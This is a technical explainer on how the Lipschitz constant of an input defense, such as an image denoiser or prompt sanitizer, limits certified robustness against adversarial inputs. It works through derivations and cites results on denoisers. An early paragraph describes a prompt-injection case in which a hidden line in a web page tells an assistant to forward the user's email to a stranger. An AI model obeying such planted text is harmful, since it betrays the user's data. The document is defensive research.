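# Lipschitz constants in input defenses for neural networks: how the chosen value limits what a defense can guarantee

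## What a Lipschitz constant says about an input defense

An input defense is a program that alters an input before a neural network processes it, to remove an attack. These attacks, called adversarial inputs, are ordinary images, recordings or texts that someone has changed, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network answers wrongly. Battista Biggio and colleagues in 2013, and independently Christian Szegedy and colleagues in 2014, showed that trained classifiers have this weakness. Attackers have since exploited it in speech recognition and language models.

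*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) tests ResNet-56, a common image classifier, on a picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs. The network scored its chosen class 10.2 points above the nearest rival, but a change to the picture of length about 0.07 eliminated that lead. Length here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The picture consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, so a change of that length, spread evenly, alters each number by about 0.0013, a third of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file. An input defense for this network might blur the picture slightly, replacing each pixel with the average of its neighborhood, to try to remove the attacker's pattern while keeping the subject recognizable.

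For a language model, the input is a prompt. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize a web page that contains a hidden line telling the assistant to forward the user's email to a stranger. A defense could remove the hidden line from the prompt while leaving an ordinary request for a summary unchanged. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt classifiers, rewriting pipelines and input sanitizers as a map D from prompts to prompts, applied before the model runs. For images, D maps images to images. Because D returns the same kind of input it receives, an engineer can put it in front of a network that somebody else trained without changing the network.

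Trying out attacks is a poor way to find out whether such a defense works. Brau and colleagues describe how, for a decade, teams have proposed input transformations and denoising front ends and shown that they stop the known attacks, only for stronger or merely better-tuned attacks to get past them. A proof would also cover attacks that nobody has tried yet, but it requires a fact about D that holds for every input, and the Lipschitz constant is the simplest such fact.

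### The constant, near a point and everywhere

The Lipschitz constant of a defense, K, is the smallest number such that

dist(D(x), D(y)) ≤ K · dist(x, y) for all inputs x and y.

If a defense has Lipschitz constant K, any two inputs come out of it at most K times as far apart as they went in. If K is 2, for example, a disturbance of size 0.1 can grow to at most 0.2. If K is at most 1, the defense never increases distances and is called nonexpansive. The network behind the defense has its own Lipschitz constant, L, so the distance between its lists of class scores for two inputs is at most L times the distance between those inputs.

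Suppose the input is a single number, the brightness of a pixel in a scanned page whose clean pixels are either black (0) or white (1). The defense D maps everything up to 0.2 to 0 and everything from 0.8 upward to 1, and rises in a straight line in between. The inputs 0.3 and 0.5 are 0.2 apart, and D sends them to 0.17 and 0.5, which are 0.33 apart. No pair of inputs has a larger ratio of output distance to input distance, so K is the slope of the line, 1/0.6, or about 1.67. This defense has a correction radius of 0.2, meaning that it undoes every disturbance of a clean pixel up to that size. Plain rounding at 0.5 would correct larger disturbances, but it has no finite K, because inputs on opposite sides of 0.5, such as 0.499 and 0.501, end up 1 apart however close they are.

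The local Lipschitz constant imposes the same bound only on inputs near a given point. Around 0.1 it is 0, because D sends the whole neighborhood to the same value, so the steep stretch does not matter to someone who cares only about inputs there. Around 0.5 it is 1.67. A defense can therefore have a large global constant and still be perfectly stable where the clean inputs lie.

The constant also describes the worst disturbance, which may be far from typical. For example, a blur that averages each pixel with its eight neighbors has K = 1 (ignoring the edges of the image), because it passes on an even brightening of the whole picture in full. Yet the same blur shrinks many other attacks considerably. If an attacker changes one pixel by 0.9, nine pixels change by 0.1 each after the blur, and the length of the disturbance drops from 0.9 to 0.3.

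Finally, K depends on how distance is measured. A rotation of the plane leaves all Euclidean distances unchanged, so its Euclidean constant is 1. If distance is instead the largest change in any single coordinate, the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) are 1 apart, but a rotation by 45 degrees can carry them to (0, 0) and (1.41, 0), which are 1.41 apart. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) gives the rule for matrices under this distance, which is that the constant equals the largest sum of absolute values in any row. That sum can be larger when there are more coordinates. For a rotation acting on the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 picture, it can reach √3,072, about 55. A claim that a defense "has constant 1" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the distance. The choice is less obvious for prompts than for images,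 since one might count edited words or compare numerical representations of the text. Distances below are Euclidean unless otherwise stated.

### Constants multiply

Put a network F with constant L behind a defense with constant K. For any two inputs,

dist(F(D(x)), F(D(y))) ≤ L · dist(D(x), D(y)) ≤ LK · dist(x, y).

The first step uses the network's bound and the second uses the defense's, so the defended network has a constant of at most LK. The same argument works for any number of stages, and engineers apply it to the layers inside a network and to chains of tools around a language model.

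Multiplying Lipschitz constants gives only an upper bound, which can be far above the true constant. Huster and colleagues give the example of the absolute value |x|, which has constant 1. The usual small network for it computes x and −x, sets whichever is negative to zero, and adds the two results. Multiplying the constants of its layers gives 2, because the product counts both branches as active at once, which never happens. Adding a defense can also make the product too high. If D shrinks the first coordinate to a tenth and doubles the second, its constant is 2. If the network behind it uses only the first coordinate, with L = 1, the true constant of the pair is 0.1, but the product is still 2. The less the defense's steepest directions overlap with the network's, the looser the bound.

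### The certified radius behind a defense

Call the gap between the winning class's score and the runner-up's the margin. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, used the margin and the Lipschitz constant together to compute a certified radius, a distance within which no disturbance can change the network's decision:

certified radius = margin / (√2 · L).

The proof is short. If the input moves by a distance δ, the list of scores moves by at most Lδ. The attacker gets the most out of that movement by lowering the winner's score and raising a rival's by equal amounts, Lδ/√2 each, which closes the gap between them by √2·Lδ. As long as this is smaller than the margin, the winner stays ahead of every rival. (With the largest-change distance for both inputs and scores, the winner could lose the full Lδ while the rival gains as much, and the factor would be 2 instead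 of √2.)

Behind a defense, the product rule replaces L with LK, and the formula becomes

certified radius = margin / (√2 · LK),

where the margin is now the one that the network shows on D(x). Take a margin of 1 and L = 1. With K = 1 the certified radius is 0.71. With K = 2 it is 0.35, and with K = 0.5 it is 1.41.

The last figure is mostly not a free gain in robustness, because the radius depends on the ratio of margin to constant. Suppose D halves every number in the input, and the scores are proportional to the input. K is then 0.5, but the margin also halves, so the radius stays at 0.71. Also, if D returns two different clean inputs unchanged, the distance between them stays the same, so K cannot be below 1. A defense with K = 0.5 can therefore leave at most one clean input unchanged.

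The ResNet-56 example shows how much the certified radius depends on the ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant. On the same picture, Brau and colleagues ran a classifier with L = 1 and obtained a certified radius of about 0.24, which implies a margin of around 0.34. ResNet-56 had a margin thirty times as large but lost it within a distance of 0.07, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 10.2/(√2 · 0.07), or roughly 103. For the formula to certify ResNet-56 at 0.24, a defense that leaves the margin unchanged would need a K below 0.3, which is impossible if it also returns clean images unchanged. An input defense therefore cannot make up for a very steep network through its global K alone. It needs either a smoother network behind it or a proof that uses more than the global K.

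The certificate also concerns only stability. If the network confidently misclassifies the clean image, it provably goes on misclassifying everything nearby.

### How far a defense can move an input

The margin certificate limits what an attacker can do. A different consequence of K limits the defense. Suppose D leaves some input z unchanged, and let x be any other input. The distance between x and D(x) is the displacement, and the triangle inequality bounds it by going through z:

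dist(x, D(x)) ≤ dist(x, z) + dist(z, D(x)) ≤ dist(x, z) + K · dist(x, z) = (K + 1) · dist(x, z).

The second step holds because z = D(z), so the distance from z to D(x) is the distance between two outputs. The bound means that a defense that leaves one input unchanged cannot move nearby inputs far. Bhatt and colleagues use it in their proof that, under certain conditions, rewriting prompts must leave some unsafe ones unsafe. No smaller bound holds in general, because on the real line the map D(x) = −Kx leaves 0 in place and moves every other x by exactly (K + 1) times its distance from 0.

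This bound lets a defense repair a slightly disturbed image even when K = 0. If x is a disturbed copy of z, the defense only has to move x back to z, a distance of dist(x, z). The bound becomes a problem when a harmful input lies close to one that the defense must not change, but far from the nearest acceptable replacement. For example, if a harmful prompt lies 0.1 from a harmless one that D returns unchanged, and every safe rewrite of the harmful prompt lies at least 0.5 from it, then (K + 1) · 0.1 must be at least 0.5, so K must be at least 4. With K = 1, the defense could move the prompt by at most 0.2, so its output would still be harmful.

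### Why a small constant and a strong correction pull apart

Suppose the network behind the defense in the scanned-page example is brittle and calls a pixel black only if its value is below 0.1. Its score is 0.1 minus the input, which is positive for black and has slope 1. Because there is only one score, the certified radius is the score divided by the Lipschitz constant, without the factor √2. For a clean black pixel and no defense, the radius is 0.1, which is also the true distance to a wrong answer.

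With the defense in front, an attacker has to push the pixel to 0.26 before D passes on a value of 0.1, so the defense more than doubles the distance that an attack must cover. But the certified distance shrinks to 0.06, which is 0.1 divided by 1.67. Judged by the global constant, the defended network is less robust than the undefended one, even though it is much more robust for this pixel.

A better proof in this case certifies a radius of 0.2 using only the correction radius. D maps every value within 0.2 of a clean black pixel to exactly 0, so the network receives the same input as it would without the attack, and its answer cannot change, whatever L is. The proof covers clean inputs and their surroundings, but not an input that starts at 0.5, where D enlarges small disturbances by two thirds.

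Widening the corrected zones increases K. If they grow from 0.2 to 0.4, D has to climb from 0 to 1 between 0.4 and 0.6, so K rises to 5. With zones of 0.49, K is 50. D must keep the clean values 0 and 1 a distance of 1 apart, so it has to stretch the distances between the zones to make up for those it removes within them. At K = 1, the corrected zones have zero width.

So a designer who uses the product LK to get certificates that hold for every input wants a small K. But undoing attacks while returning clean inputs unchanged (utility preservation) may require a large K, either because clean inputs lie close together, as here, or because the displacement bound requires it. A defense that is allowed to alter clean inputs slightly can have a smaller K and still pull disturbed inputs closer together, but the network then works on images or prompts that differ slightly from the ones the user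 supplied.

### Setting and bounding the constant

For a blur or another linear filter, one can calculate K directly as the spectral norm of the filter's matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. Many defenses are themselves neural networks, and for these the product rule gives an upper bound on K. Each linear layer contributes its spectral norm to the product, and ReLU, the common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, contributes 1. For a shortcut around layers, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) derives a bound of 1 plus the constant of the bypassed part. Denoisers that estimate the noise in an image and subtract it from the input have such a shortcut, so their general bound exceeds 1 unless the noise estimate is constant, even when the true K does not.

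Adding a penalty to the training objective can lower the constant. One such penalty grows as the weight matrices depart from orthogonal ones, which preserve Euclidean length and so have constant 1. Another grows with the network's slope at sampled inputs. These penalties make the network flatter but don't guarantee a particular K, because training balances them against the main task and the second covers only the sampled inputs. A designer can guarantee the bound by building it into the weights. Spectral normalization does this by dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm. Other methods compute each matrix from unrestricted parameters with a formula that always produces an orthogonal matrix, or restrict the training steps so that an orthogonal matrix stays orthogonal. Multiplying the output of a network with constant 1 by 2 gives a network with constant 2, so the same methods work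 for other values of the constant.

Luo and colleagues note that the standard attention layers in transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Local bounds exist, but they grow with the length of the text and the size of the numbers representing it. A defense that rewrites prompts with an ordinary transformer therefore has no ready-made K.

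Methods for measuring the Lipschitz constant of an existing network trade computation against reliability. The product of layer norms is quick to compute but often far too high. Sampling slopes near an input tends to give realistic figures but doesn't prove a bound, because the steepest spot may lie between the samples. Integer programming can find the exact constant for some ReLU networks, but it needs so much computation that it is limited to small ones. The certificate divides by the constant, so an estimate that is too low produces a radius that is too large. Power iteration, the usual quick method for spectral norms, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives an estimate that is too low. Brau and colleagues report a demonstration in which flaws in a published certifier caused it to certify a model as robust on 98.42% of the test images in MNIST, a set of handwritten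 digits, at distance 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance.

Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard even for networks with two layers, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can do it for all such networks in time polynomial in their size. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, showed under standard assumptions that no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a tight estimate, and *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) extended this to any multiplicative factor for networks with three layers. Even for convex networks with one hidden layer, Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026) proved in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* that it is NP-complete to decide whether the constant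 reaches a given value. According to *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026), even when the network's input is a single number, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an approximation ratio below 22/21 unless P = NP. These are worst-case results, and a particular denoiser may be easy to analyze, but someone who needs a guarantee does better to design the denoiser to satisfy a chosen K than to measure K afterward.

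### Classifiers with a constant of one in 2026

The certificate behind a defense can only be as good as the network's ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant, so progress on classifiers with L = 1 matters. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) lists these classifiers as one of the two leading approaches to certified robustness in Euclidean distance. The other is randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over the classifier's answers to noisy copies of the input. For a long time, classifiers with L = 1 were small and did poorly on large image collections. In *LipNeXt* (2026), Hu, Hu and Fredrikson trained versions with up to two billion parameters. The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least a stated distance.

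On CIFAR-10, their best model, trained with additional synthetic images, classifies 92.7% of the test images correctly and certifies 81.7% at a distance of 36/255, about 0.14. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the two-billion-parameter model classifies 57.0% correctly and certifies 41.2% at the same distance. A version trained for a distance of 1 classifies 41.0% of ImageNet correctly and certifies 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for an earlier model of the same family.

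These distances are still small compared with what the data would permit. Huster and colleagues found that 95% of CIFAR-10 images lie at least 4.58 from the nearest image of a different class, and they constructed a function that would certify such images up to half that distance, 2.29. But the function memorizes the dataset, so it would probably do badly on new images.

The CIFAR-10 results also show how a larger K reduces the share of images certified at a given radius. Suppose a defense returns the test images unchanged and has K = 2. Certified radii computed from the product LK are then half those of the classifier alone, so an image is certified at 36/255 only if the classifier alone certifies it at 72/255. Hu and colleagues report 68.6% at 72/255, compared with 81.7% at 36/255, the radius needed when K = 1. With K = 3, the classifier must certify the image at 108/255, and the share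 falls to 55.8%.

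## Denoisers held to a constant of one

A denoiser takes an image covered in random noise and estimates the clean image. Engineers use denoisers to restore blurred or low-resolution photographs in a loop called plug-and-play, which repeatedly adjusts the image to fit the measured data better and then denoises the result. If the denoiser enlarges small differences, errors can build up from round to round. *Viscosity Stabilized Plug-and-Play Reconstruction* (Sinha, Mukherjee and Chaudhury, 2025) shows an example in which the image improved for 15 rounds and then filled with artifacts. Proofs that the loop converges often require a Lipschitz constant K ≤ 1 or something stricter, so restoration researchers have worked for years on good denoisers that meet this requirement.

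Treating these denoisers as input defenses is an inference, because their designers measure the quality of restored images, not resistance to attacks on a classifier. Denoisers have been used as defenses before, though. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), for example, puts one in front of an already trained classifier. The limits below follow from K alone, so they hold for any defense with K ≤ 1.

### Which images can stay unchanged

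A defense with K below 1 brings any two images closer together, so it can leave at most one unchanged. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a map of the whole space into itself with K below 1 has exactly one unchanged point, and applying the map repeatedly leads to that point from any start. For example, D(x) = 0.9x reduces the brightness of every image by a tenth. Only the black image stays unchanged, and after 50 applications any other image has about half a percent of its original brightness.

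The extreme case is D(x) = 0, which turns every input black. It has K = 0, so no attack can change its output, but it also erases every picture. *Plug-and-Play ADMM for Image Restoration* (Chan, Wang and Elgendy, 2016) excludes this map from its convergence proof by requiring that the displacement shrink to zero as the denoising strength does. A constant slightly below 1 can do much less damage. For example, D(x) = 0.99x moves a picture by 1% of its length, which a classifier may well tolerate. A denoiser with K below 1 therefore can't return clean images exactly, but it can still return close approximations.

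At K = 1 a defense D can leave many images unchanged, but those images must form a convex set, meaning that every point on the straight line between any two of them is also in the set. Let x and y be unchanged images a distance d apart, and let z be the blend that lies a fraction t of the way from x to y. Then z is td from x and (1 − t)d from y. D cannot increase distances, so D(z) is at most td from x and at most (1 − t)d from y. These limits add up to d, so D(z) must lie on the line between x and y, at the same position as z. D therefore leaves z unchanged too.

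The argument depends on Euclidean distance. If distance is instead the largest change in any coordinate, the map that sends (a, b) to (a, |a|) is nonexpansive, but the points it leaves unchanged form a V, which is not convex. In Euclidean distance, the same map sends (0, 0) and (1, 0), which are 1 apart, to (0, 0) and (1, 1), which are about 1.41 apart, so its constant is above 1.

A nonexpansive defense that returns a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a truck unchanged must also return every blend, or weighted average, of the two unchanged. If an attacker shifts the cat picture slightly toward the truck picture, the result is such a blend, and the defense returns it with the attack intact. The same holds for every pair of clean images, and for blends of blends. A defense with K = 1 can therefore remove only disturbances that move an image outside the set of all these blends. On the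 scanned page, where clean pixels are 0 or 1, it must leave every shade of gray unchanged and can only bring values below 0 or above 1 back into range. Real photographs do not form a convex set, so a map that moves each input to the nearest clean image needs a K above 1.

### The two-point inequality

No defense with K = 1 can guarantee that disturbed images come out closer to the originals than they went in, even if it doesn't have to return clean images exactly.

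Take two clean images x and y a distance d apart. An attacker moves x by a distance r straight toward y, giving x′, or moves y by r straight toward x, giving y′. As long as r is less than half of d, the two disturbed images are d − 2r apart, and after the defense they are at most K(d − 2r) apart. Call the distance from D(x′) to x the error left at x, and likewise for y. Going from x to D(x′), on to D(y′) and from there to y cannot be shorter than going straight from x to y, so

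d ≤ (error at x) + K(d − 2r) + (error at y),

and therefore

(error at x) + (error at y) ≥ d − K(d − 2r).

With K = 1, the right-hand side is 2r, so the average error after the defense is at least r, the size of the original disturbance. If the defense reduces the error at one image below r, the error at the other must be above r. With K below 1, the bound is higher because the defense also moves the two images closer together.

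Suppose the clean images are 10 apart and the disturbances have size 2. The two errors add up to at least 10 − 6K, so the average error is at least 3.5 at K = 1/2, 2 at K = 1, and 1 at K = 4/3. From K = 5/3, the inequality no longer rules out a defense that undoes both disturbances completely. For images d apart and disturbances of size r, this threshold is K = d/(d − 2r). The scanned-page defense has d = 1 and r = 0.2, which gives a threshold of 1.67. Its constant equals this threshold, so no defense with a smaller constant could correct pixels over the same range.

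A defense can beat the average at one image if it does worse at the other. For example, shifting every input by 2 in the direction from y to x is a nonexpansive map. It restores x′ to x exactly, but it raises the error at y from 2 to 4 and introduces an error of 2 in both clean images.

For small attacks on well-separated images, the K required is only slightly above 1. Most CIFAR-10 images lie at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class. For a pair at that distance and a disturbance of 36/255, the inequality allows complete correction when K is at least 1.07. That is a minimum for one pair, and a defense that has to handle all images at once may need much more. Still, holding K to exactly 1 rules out any guarantee of this kind of correction, whereas raising it to 1.07 reduces each certified radius by only about 6%.

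A nonexpansive denoiser can still remove random noise, because random noise rarely points from one clean image toward another. In a space of n dimensions, noise of length r typically has a component of about r/√n along any given line. For CIFAR-10, with n = 3,072, noise of length 2 moves an image only about 0.04 toward or away from a particular other image. A nonexpansive map can remove nearly all of the rest, for instance by projecting onto the line through the two clean images. But an attacker can put the whole disturbance in the direction that the defense cannot correct, so a good score against random noise is weak evidence of robustness to attacks.

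### What the constraint costs in image quality

The usual score for denoisers is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. For pixel values from 0 to 255, PSNR is 10 · log₁₀(255² / mean squared error), so a drop of one decibel means the mean squared error is about 26% larger. The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise on the same scale.

Good denoisers do not automatically have K ≤ 1. Chan and colleagues give a counterexample for non-local means, a classical method that averages similar patches of an image. In *Learning pseudo-contractive denoisers for inverse problems*, Wei, Chen and Li (2024) measured the local slope of DRUNet, a widely used denoising network, on the 12 grayscale images of Set12. The local slope is the largest factor by which the network stretches a tiny disturbance of a given image. Its highest value was 2.1 at σ = 15, 3.9 at σ = 25 and 6.1 at σ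 = 40. The rise fits the two-point inequality, since a denoiser that pulls inputs back over larger distances has to stretch more in between.

To make DRUNet nonexpansive, Wei and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective that grows with the local slope at noisy training images. They trained other versions the same way with weaker constraints. The table gives each version's PSNR on Set12 and the Lipschitz constant its constraint would imply if it held for every input.

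| Version of DRUNet | Implied bound on K | σ = 15 | σ = 25 | σ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | none | 33.08 | 30.80 | 28.76 |
| Strictly pseudo-contractive | 3 | 32.90 | 30.59 | 28.44 |
| Constrained residual | 2 | 31.71 | 29.04 | 26.45 |
| Nonexpansive | 1 | 31.68 | 29.57 | 27.18 |

Holding DRUNet to K = 1 lowers its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) by 1.2 to 1.6 decibels, which means a mean squared error 33% to 44% larger. The constrained network falls behind FFDNet, an older and simpler denoiser that reached 32.08, 29.99 and 27.90 decibels without a constraint. The strictly pseudo-contractive version of DRUNet loses only 0.2 to 0.3 decibels. It has the form 2N(x) − x, where N is nonexpansive, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 2 + 1 = 3. Most of the loss therefore occurs between K = 3 and K = 1, but a defender who uses the pseudo-contractive version has to divide certified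 radii by 3.

Sinha, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) ran the strictly pseudo-contractive denoiser in the restoration loop for which Wei and colleagues had proved convergence. In *Trainable Nonexpansive Denoisers for Contractive Image Reconstruction*, they report that the loop diverged on one test image. They attribute this to inputs unlike the training images, where the penalty had not enforced the constraint. An attacker would search for such inputs, which occur only occasionally and by accident in restoration.

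### Constraining the residual instead

Many restoration researchers constrain the residual x − D(x), the denoiser's estimate of the noise. *A Neural-Network-Based Convex Regularizer for Inverse Problems* (Goujon, Neumayer and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the usual practice, because constraining the denoiser itself to be nonexpansive degrades its performance.

Hurault, Leclaire and Papadakis (2022), in *Proximal Denoiser for Convergent Plug-and-Play Optimization with Nonconvex Regularization*, compared constraining the slope of a denoiser with constraining the slope of its residual. When they trained DRUNet with a penalty strong enough to bring its slope below 1 on the test images, denoising quality dropped severely. With a weaker penalty, the slope stayed between 1.06 and 1.20. Constraining the residual to a slope below 1 reduced quality much less, by 0.23 decibels at σ = 5 and 0.64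 at σ = 25 on color photographs, compared with the same kind of denoiser without the constraint. When both were used for deblurring in the same restoration loop, the denoiser with the constrained residual scored 30.57 decibels at the lowest noise level and 26.61 at the highest, while the nonexpansive denoiser scored 30.25 and 25.30.

Wei and colleagues' results limit this finding. In their table, the constrained residual is ahead by only 0.03 decibels at σ = 15 and behind by 0.5 and 0.7 at the higher noise levels. They conclude that the residual constraint is harmful when the noise is strong. They also state the constraint as a residual constant of at most 1/2, but the trained network cannot have satisfied it. A denoiser with that constant could remove, on average, at most half the length of the noise, and a score of 26.45 decibels at σ = 40 means that the network removed about 70%.

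A constrained residual also gives a defender something quite different from K ≤ 1. If the residual has constant c, then

(1 − c) · dist(x, y) ≤ dist(D(x), D(y)) ≤ (1 + c) · dist(x, y),

because the outputs differ by the difference of the inputs minus the difference of the residuals. The upper bound means that K can be almost 2 when c is just below 1, so the certified radius may be only about half as large. The lower bound means that two different inputs never produce the same output. Such a defense cannot turn a disturbed image and its clean original into the same picture, so its correction radius is zero. With c = 0.9, at least a tenth of every disturbance survives. For restoration this property is welcome, and Hurault and colleagues use it in their convergence proof, but a defense that is supposed to erase attacks needs the opposite.

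Even the residual constraint may fail in use. *Averaged Deep Denoisers for Image Regularization* (2022) measured the distance between successive images in a restoration loop before and after denoising. A network trained to have a nonexpansive residual violated that constraint during the loop, and the network itself increased the distance in many iterations.

### Nonexpansive by design

The alternative to a penalty is to build K ≤ 1 into the network. In *Provably Contractive and High-Quality Denoisers for Convergent Restoration*, Shukla and Nair (2026) tried this on DnCNN, a standard denoising network, using spectral normalization with exactly computed norms. The resulting network removed almost no noise. At σ = 15 it scored 24.84 decibels on color photographs, compared with about 24.6 for the noisy images and 33.63 for the unmodified network.

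Sinha, Banerjee and colleagues designed a more successful denoiser, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the 225 pixels in the 15-by-15 square centered on it. A small neural network chooses the weights by comparing a reference image with shifted copies of that image, and it learns to give weight to regions that look alike. Once the weights are fixed, denoising is a linear map given by a matrix of nonnegative weights.

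Averaging alone does not ensure K ≤ 1. Suppose both output pixels of a two-pixel image copy the first input pixel. Each output is a proper weighted average, but a change of 0.1 in the first input pixel changes both outputs by 0.1, a total change of length about 0.14. The denoiser therefore uses a symmetric matrix, in which pixel i counts as much in the average for pixel j as j does in the average for i. Reusing each weight for the reverse shift makes the weights symmetric. Dividing by the total weight breaks that symmetry, and a final rescaling restores it. A symmetric matrix with nonnegative entries and rows that sum to 1 has all its eigenvalues between −1 and 1, so it cannot stretch any vector, and K is exactly 1.

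| PSNR on 68 color photographs | σ = 15 | σ = 25 | σ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM3D (classical method) | 31.18 | 28.68 | 25.77 |
| Weighted-average denoiser | 33.64 | 31.03 | 27.72 |
| Unconstrained DRUNet | 34.35 | 31.73 | 28.53 |

The gap to DRUNet is 0.7 to 0.8 decibels, about half of what Wei and colleagues lost with the penalty, although the two teams used different test images. These scores come from the version without the final rescaling, but the proof of K = 1 covers only the version that includes it.

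A larger obstacle to using this denoiser as a defense is that the proof holds the reference image fixed. That is reasonable in the restoration loop, where the user can freeze the reference after some warm-up rounds. A classifier's defense, however, has to compute the weights from the single picture it receives, which the attacker has already altered. The attack then changes the weights as well as the pixels, so the bound no longer applies to the whole map from input to output. Even with a fixed reference, the proof of convergence implies that the symmetric version leaves only completely flat images unchanged, so it blurs every real photograph at least a little.

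Shukla and Nair's own 30-layer denoiser has a similar gap. Each layer mixes the current image with the original noisy one, shrinks the fine detail in the result and applies a filter whose norm the designers control exactly. On color photographs, the denoiser scores 32.74, 29.78 and 25.61 decibels at σ = 15, 25 and 50. This is about 2 decibels better than earlier denoisers with a provable constant of at most 1, and about 1 decibel below Restormer, a much larger unconstrained network. Shukla and Nair also show examples in which mild JPEG compression of the input harms Restormer's output but not their denoiser's.

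The claim that a disturbance cannot grow between input and output rests on a proof that each layer has a constant below 1 with respect to the current image while the noisy image stays fixed. But a disturbance of the input also changes the noisy image, which every layer mixes in again. If the mix is half and half, the same layer-by-layer argument lets each layer add the full size of the original disturbance, so the bound after 30 layers is about 31 instead of 1. The true constant may be far smaller than 31, but the proof does not show that it is at most 1.

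The denoiser of Goujon and colleagues does have K ≤ 1 with respect to the noisy input itself. It returns the image x that minimizes ½ · dist(x, y)² + R(x), where y is the noisy input and R is a penalty on roughness that a small network has learned and that is convex by construction. For two inputs y₁ and y₂ with outputs x₁ and x₂, the condition for a minimum gives

(x₁ − x₂) + (∇R(x₁) − ∇R(x₂)) = y₁ − y₂.

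Because R is convex, the difference of its gradients has a nonnegative inner product with x₁ − x₂. The left-hand side is therefore at least as long as x₁ − x₂, so dist(x₁, x₂) ≤ dist(y₁, y₂). The proof covers every input, including any an attacker chooses. The guarantee again comes with lower image quality. In a deblurring comparison by Shukla and Nair, this denoiser scored 25.11 decibels, compared with 26.23 for theirs and 26.12 for DRUNet in the same loop.

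### What a constant of one guarantees

If a defense D has K ≤ 1 with respect to its input, the defended system's certified radius at x is at least the classifier's certified radius ρ at D(x). Any attack that moves x by less than ρ moves D(x) by less than ρ, so the classifier's decision stays the same. This holds whether ρ comes from the margin and L or is obtained in some other way.

This radius is the one at D(x), not at x, so it shrinks if the denoiser blurs a clean picture enough to make the classifier less confident. But the defense never amplifies the attack. The classifier with L = 1 that had a certified radius of 0.24 on a CIFAR-10 picture keeps that radius behind a nonexpansive defense if the margin stays the same. Behind a denoiser with the slope of 6.1 that Wei and colleagues measured, the product rule would certify at most 0.04.

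## Moving an input to the nearest clean point

Suppose a defender has the complete set of clean inputs and replaces every input with the nearest member of that set. This map is the projection onto the set. Real photographs do not form a convex set, so the projection's Lipschitz constant K is above 1. Its size depends on how sharply the set bends and how close together its separate parts are.

### The reach of a set

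*Curvature Measures* (Federer, 1959) introduced the reach of a set, a number that reflects both how sharply the set curves and how close its separate parts come to each other. The reach R is the largest distance such that every point closer than R to the set has a single nearest point in it. For example, a circle of radius 10, without its interior, has reach 10, because the only point on the page with more than one nearest point on the circle is the center, which is 10 away. Two dots a distance d apart have reach d/2, because the points equally close to both form a line midway between them, which comes within d/2 of each dot.

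A shape with an inward corner, such as a V, has reach zero, because points just above the tip are equally close to both arms. A closed set has infinite reach exactly when it is convex.

Arias-Castro and Chau (2020), in *Minimax Estimation of Distances on a Surface and Minimax Manifold Learning*, restate that a smooth surface with a larger reach can curve less. Roughly, a surface with reach R never bends more tightly than a circle of radius R. A theorem by Ivanov, Lopushanski and Ivanov (2023), in *Shortest curves in proximally smooth sets*, implies that if two points of a set with reach R are less than 2R apart, a curve inside the set joins them. The reach of the clean data is therefore at most half the smallest gap between its separate pieces.

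The reach is a worst-case value. For a finite collection of photographs, it is half the distance between the two closest ones, so a single pair of near-duplicates brings it close to zero. Federer also defined the reach at a single point of the set, and the theorem below needs only the reach at the two clean points that the projection returns. Near well-separated photographs, the bound can be much better than one based on the reach of the whole collection.

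### Federer's bound

Write P for the projection. Federer proved that for any two inputs x and y within distance r of the set, with r smaller than R,

dist(P(x), P(y)) ≤ R/(R − r) · dist(x, y).

Two inputs that lie a distance of 5 inside the circle of radius 10 sit on a smaller circle of radius 5. The projection moves them straight outward onto the larger circle, which doubles the distance between them. The formula gives the same factor, 10/(10 − 5) = 2.

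Ivanov and colleagues give a short proof of a slightly stronger statement. Let a be the clean point nearest to x, at distance s, and let b be the clean point nearest to y, at distance t. Place a ball of radius R so that it touches the set at a, on the side where x lies. Because the set has reach R, no clean point lies inside this ball. In particular b does not, and writing that out as an inequality gives

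(x − a) · (b − a) ≤ (s/2R) · dist(a, b)²,

where the dot on the left is the inner product. The same argument for y gives (y − b) · (a − b) ≤ (t/2R) · dist(a, b)². Together they yield

(x − y) · (a − b) ≥ (1 − (s + t)/2R) · dist(a, b)².

The left-hand side is at most dist(x, y) · dist(a, b), so dividing by dist(a, b) leaves

dist(a, b) ≤ 2R/(2R − s − t) · dist(x, y).

If s and t are both at most r, this implies Federer's bound. It is sharper when one of the inputs is clean. If the other lies R/2 from the set, for example, the factor is 4/3, whereas Federer's formula gives 2.

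Neither bound applies to inputs far from the set, where the projection can jump. With two dots, it jumps at the midline, just as rounding does at 0.5, so it has no finite K over the whole space. Brau and colleagues note that a classifier's final label likewise has no Lipschitz constant unless it never changes, even when the scores have one. A defender can avoid the jump by using the projection only within r of the clean set and a smoother map farther out. Kirszbraun's theorem shows that, in Euclidean space, such an extension exists with the same constant, though it may send distant inputs to points that are not clean.

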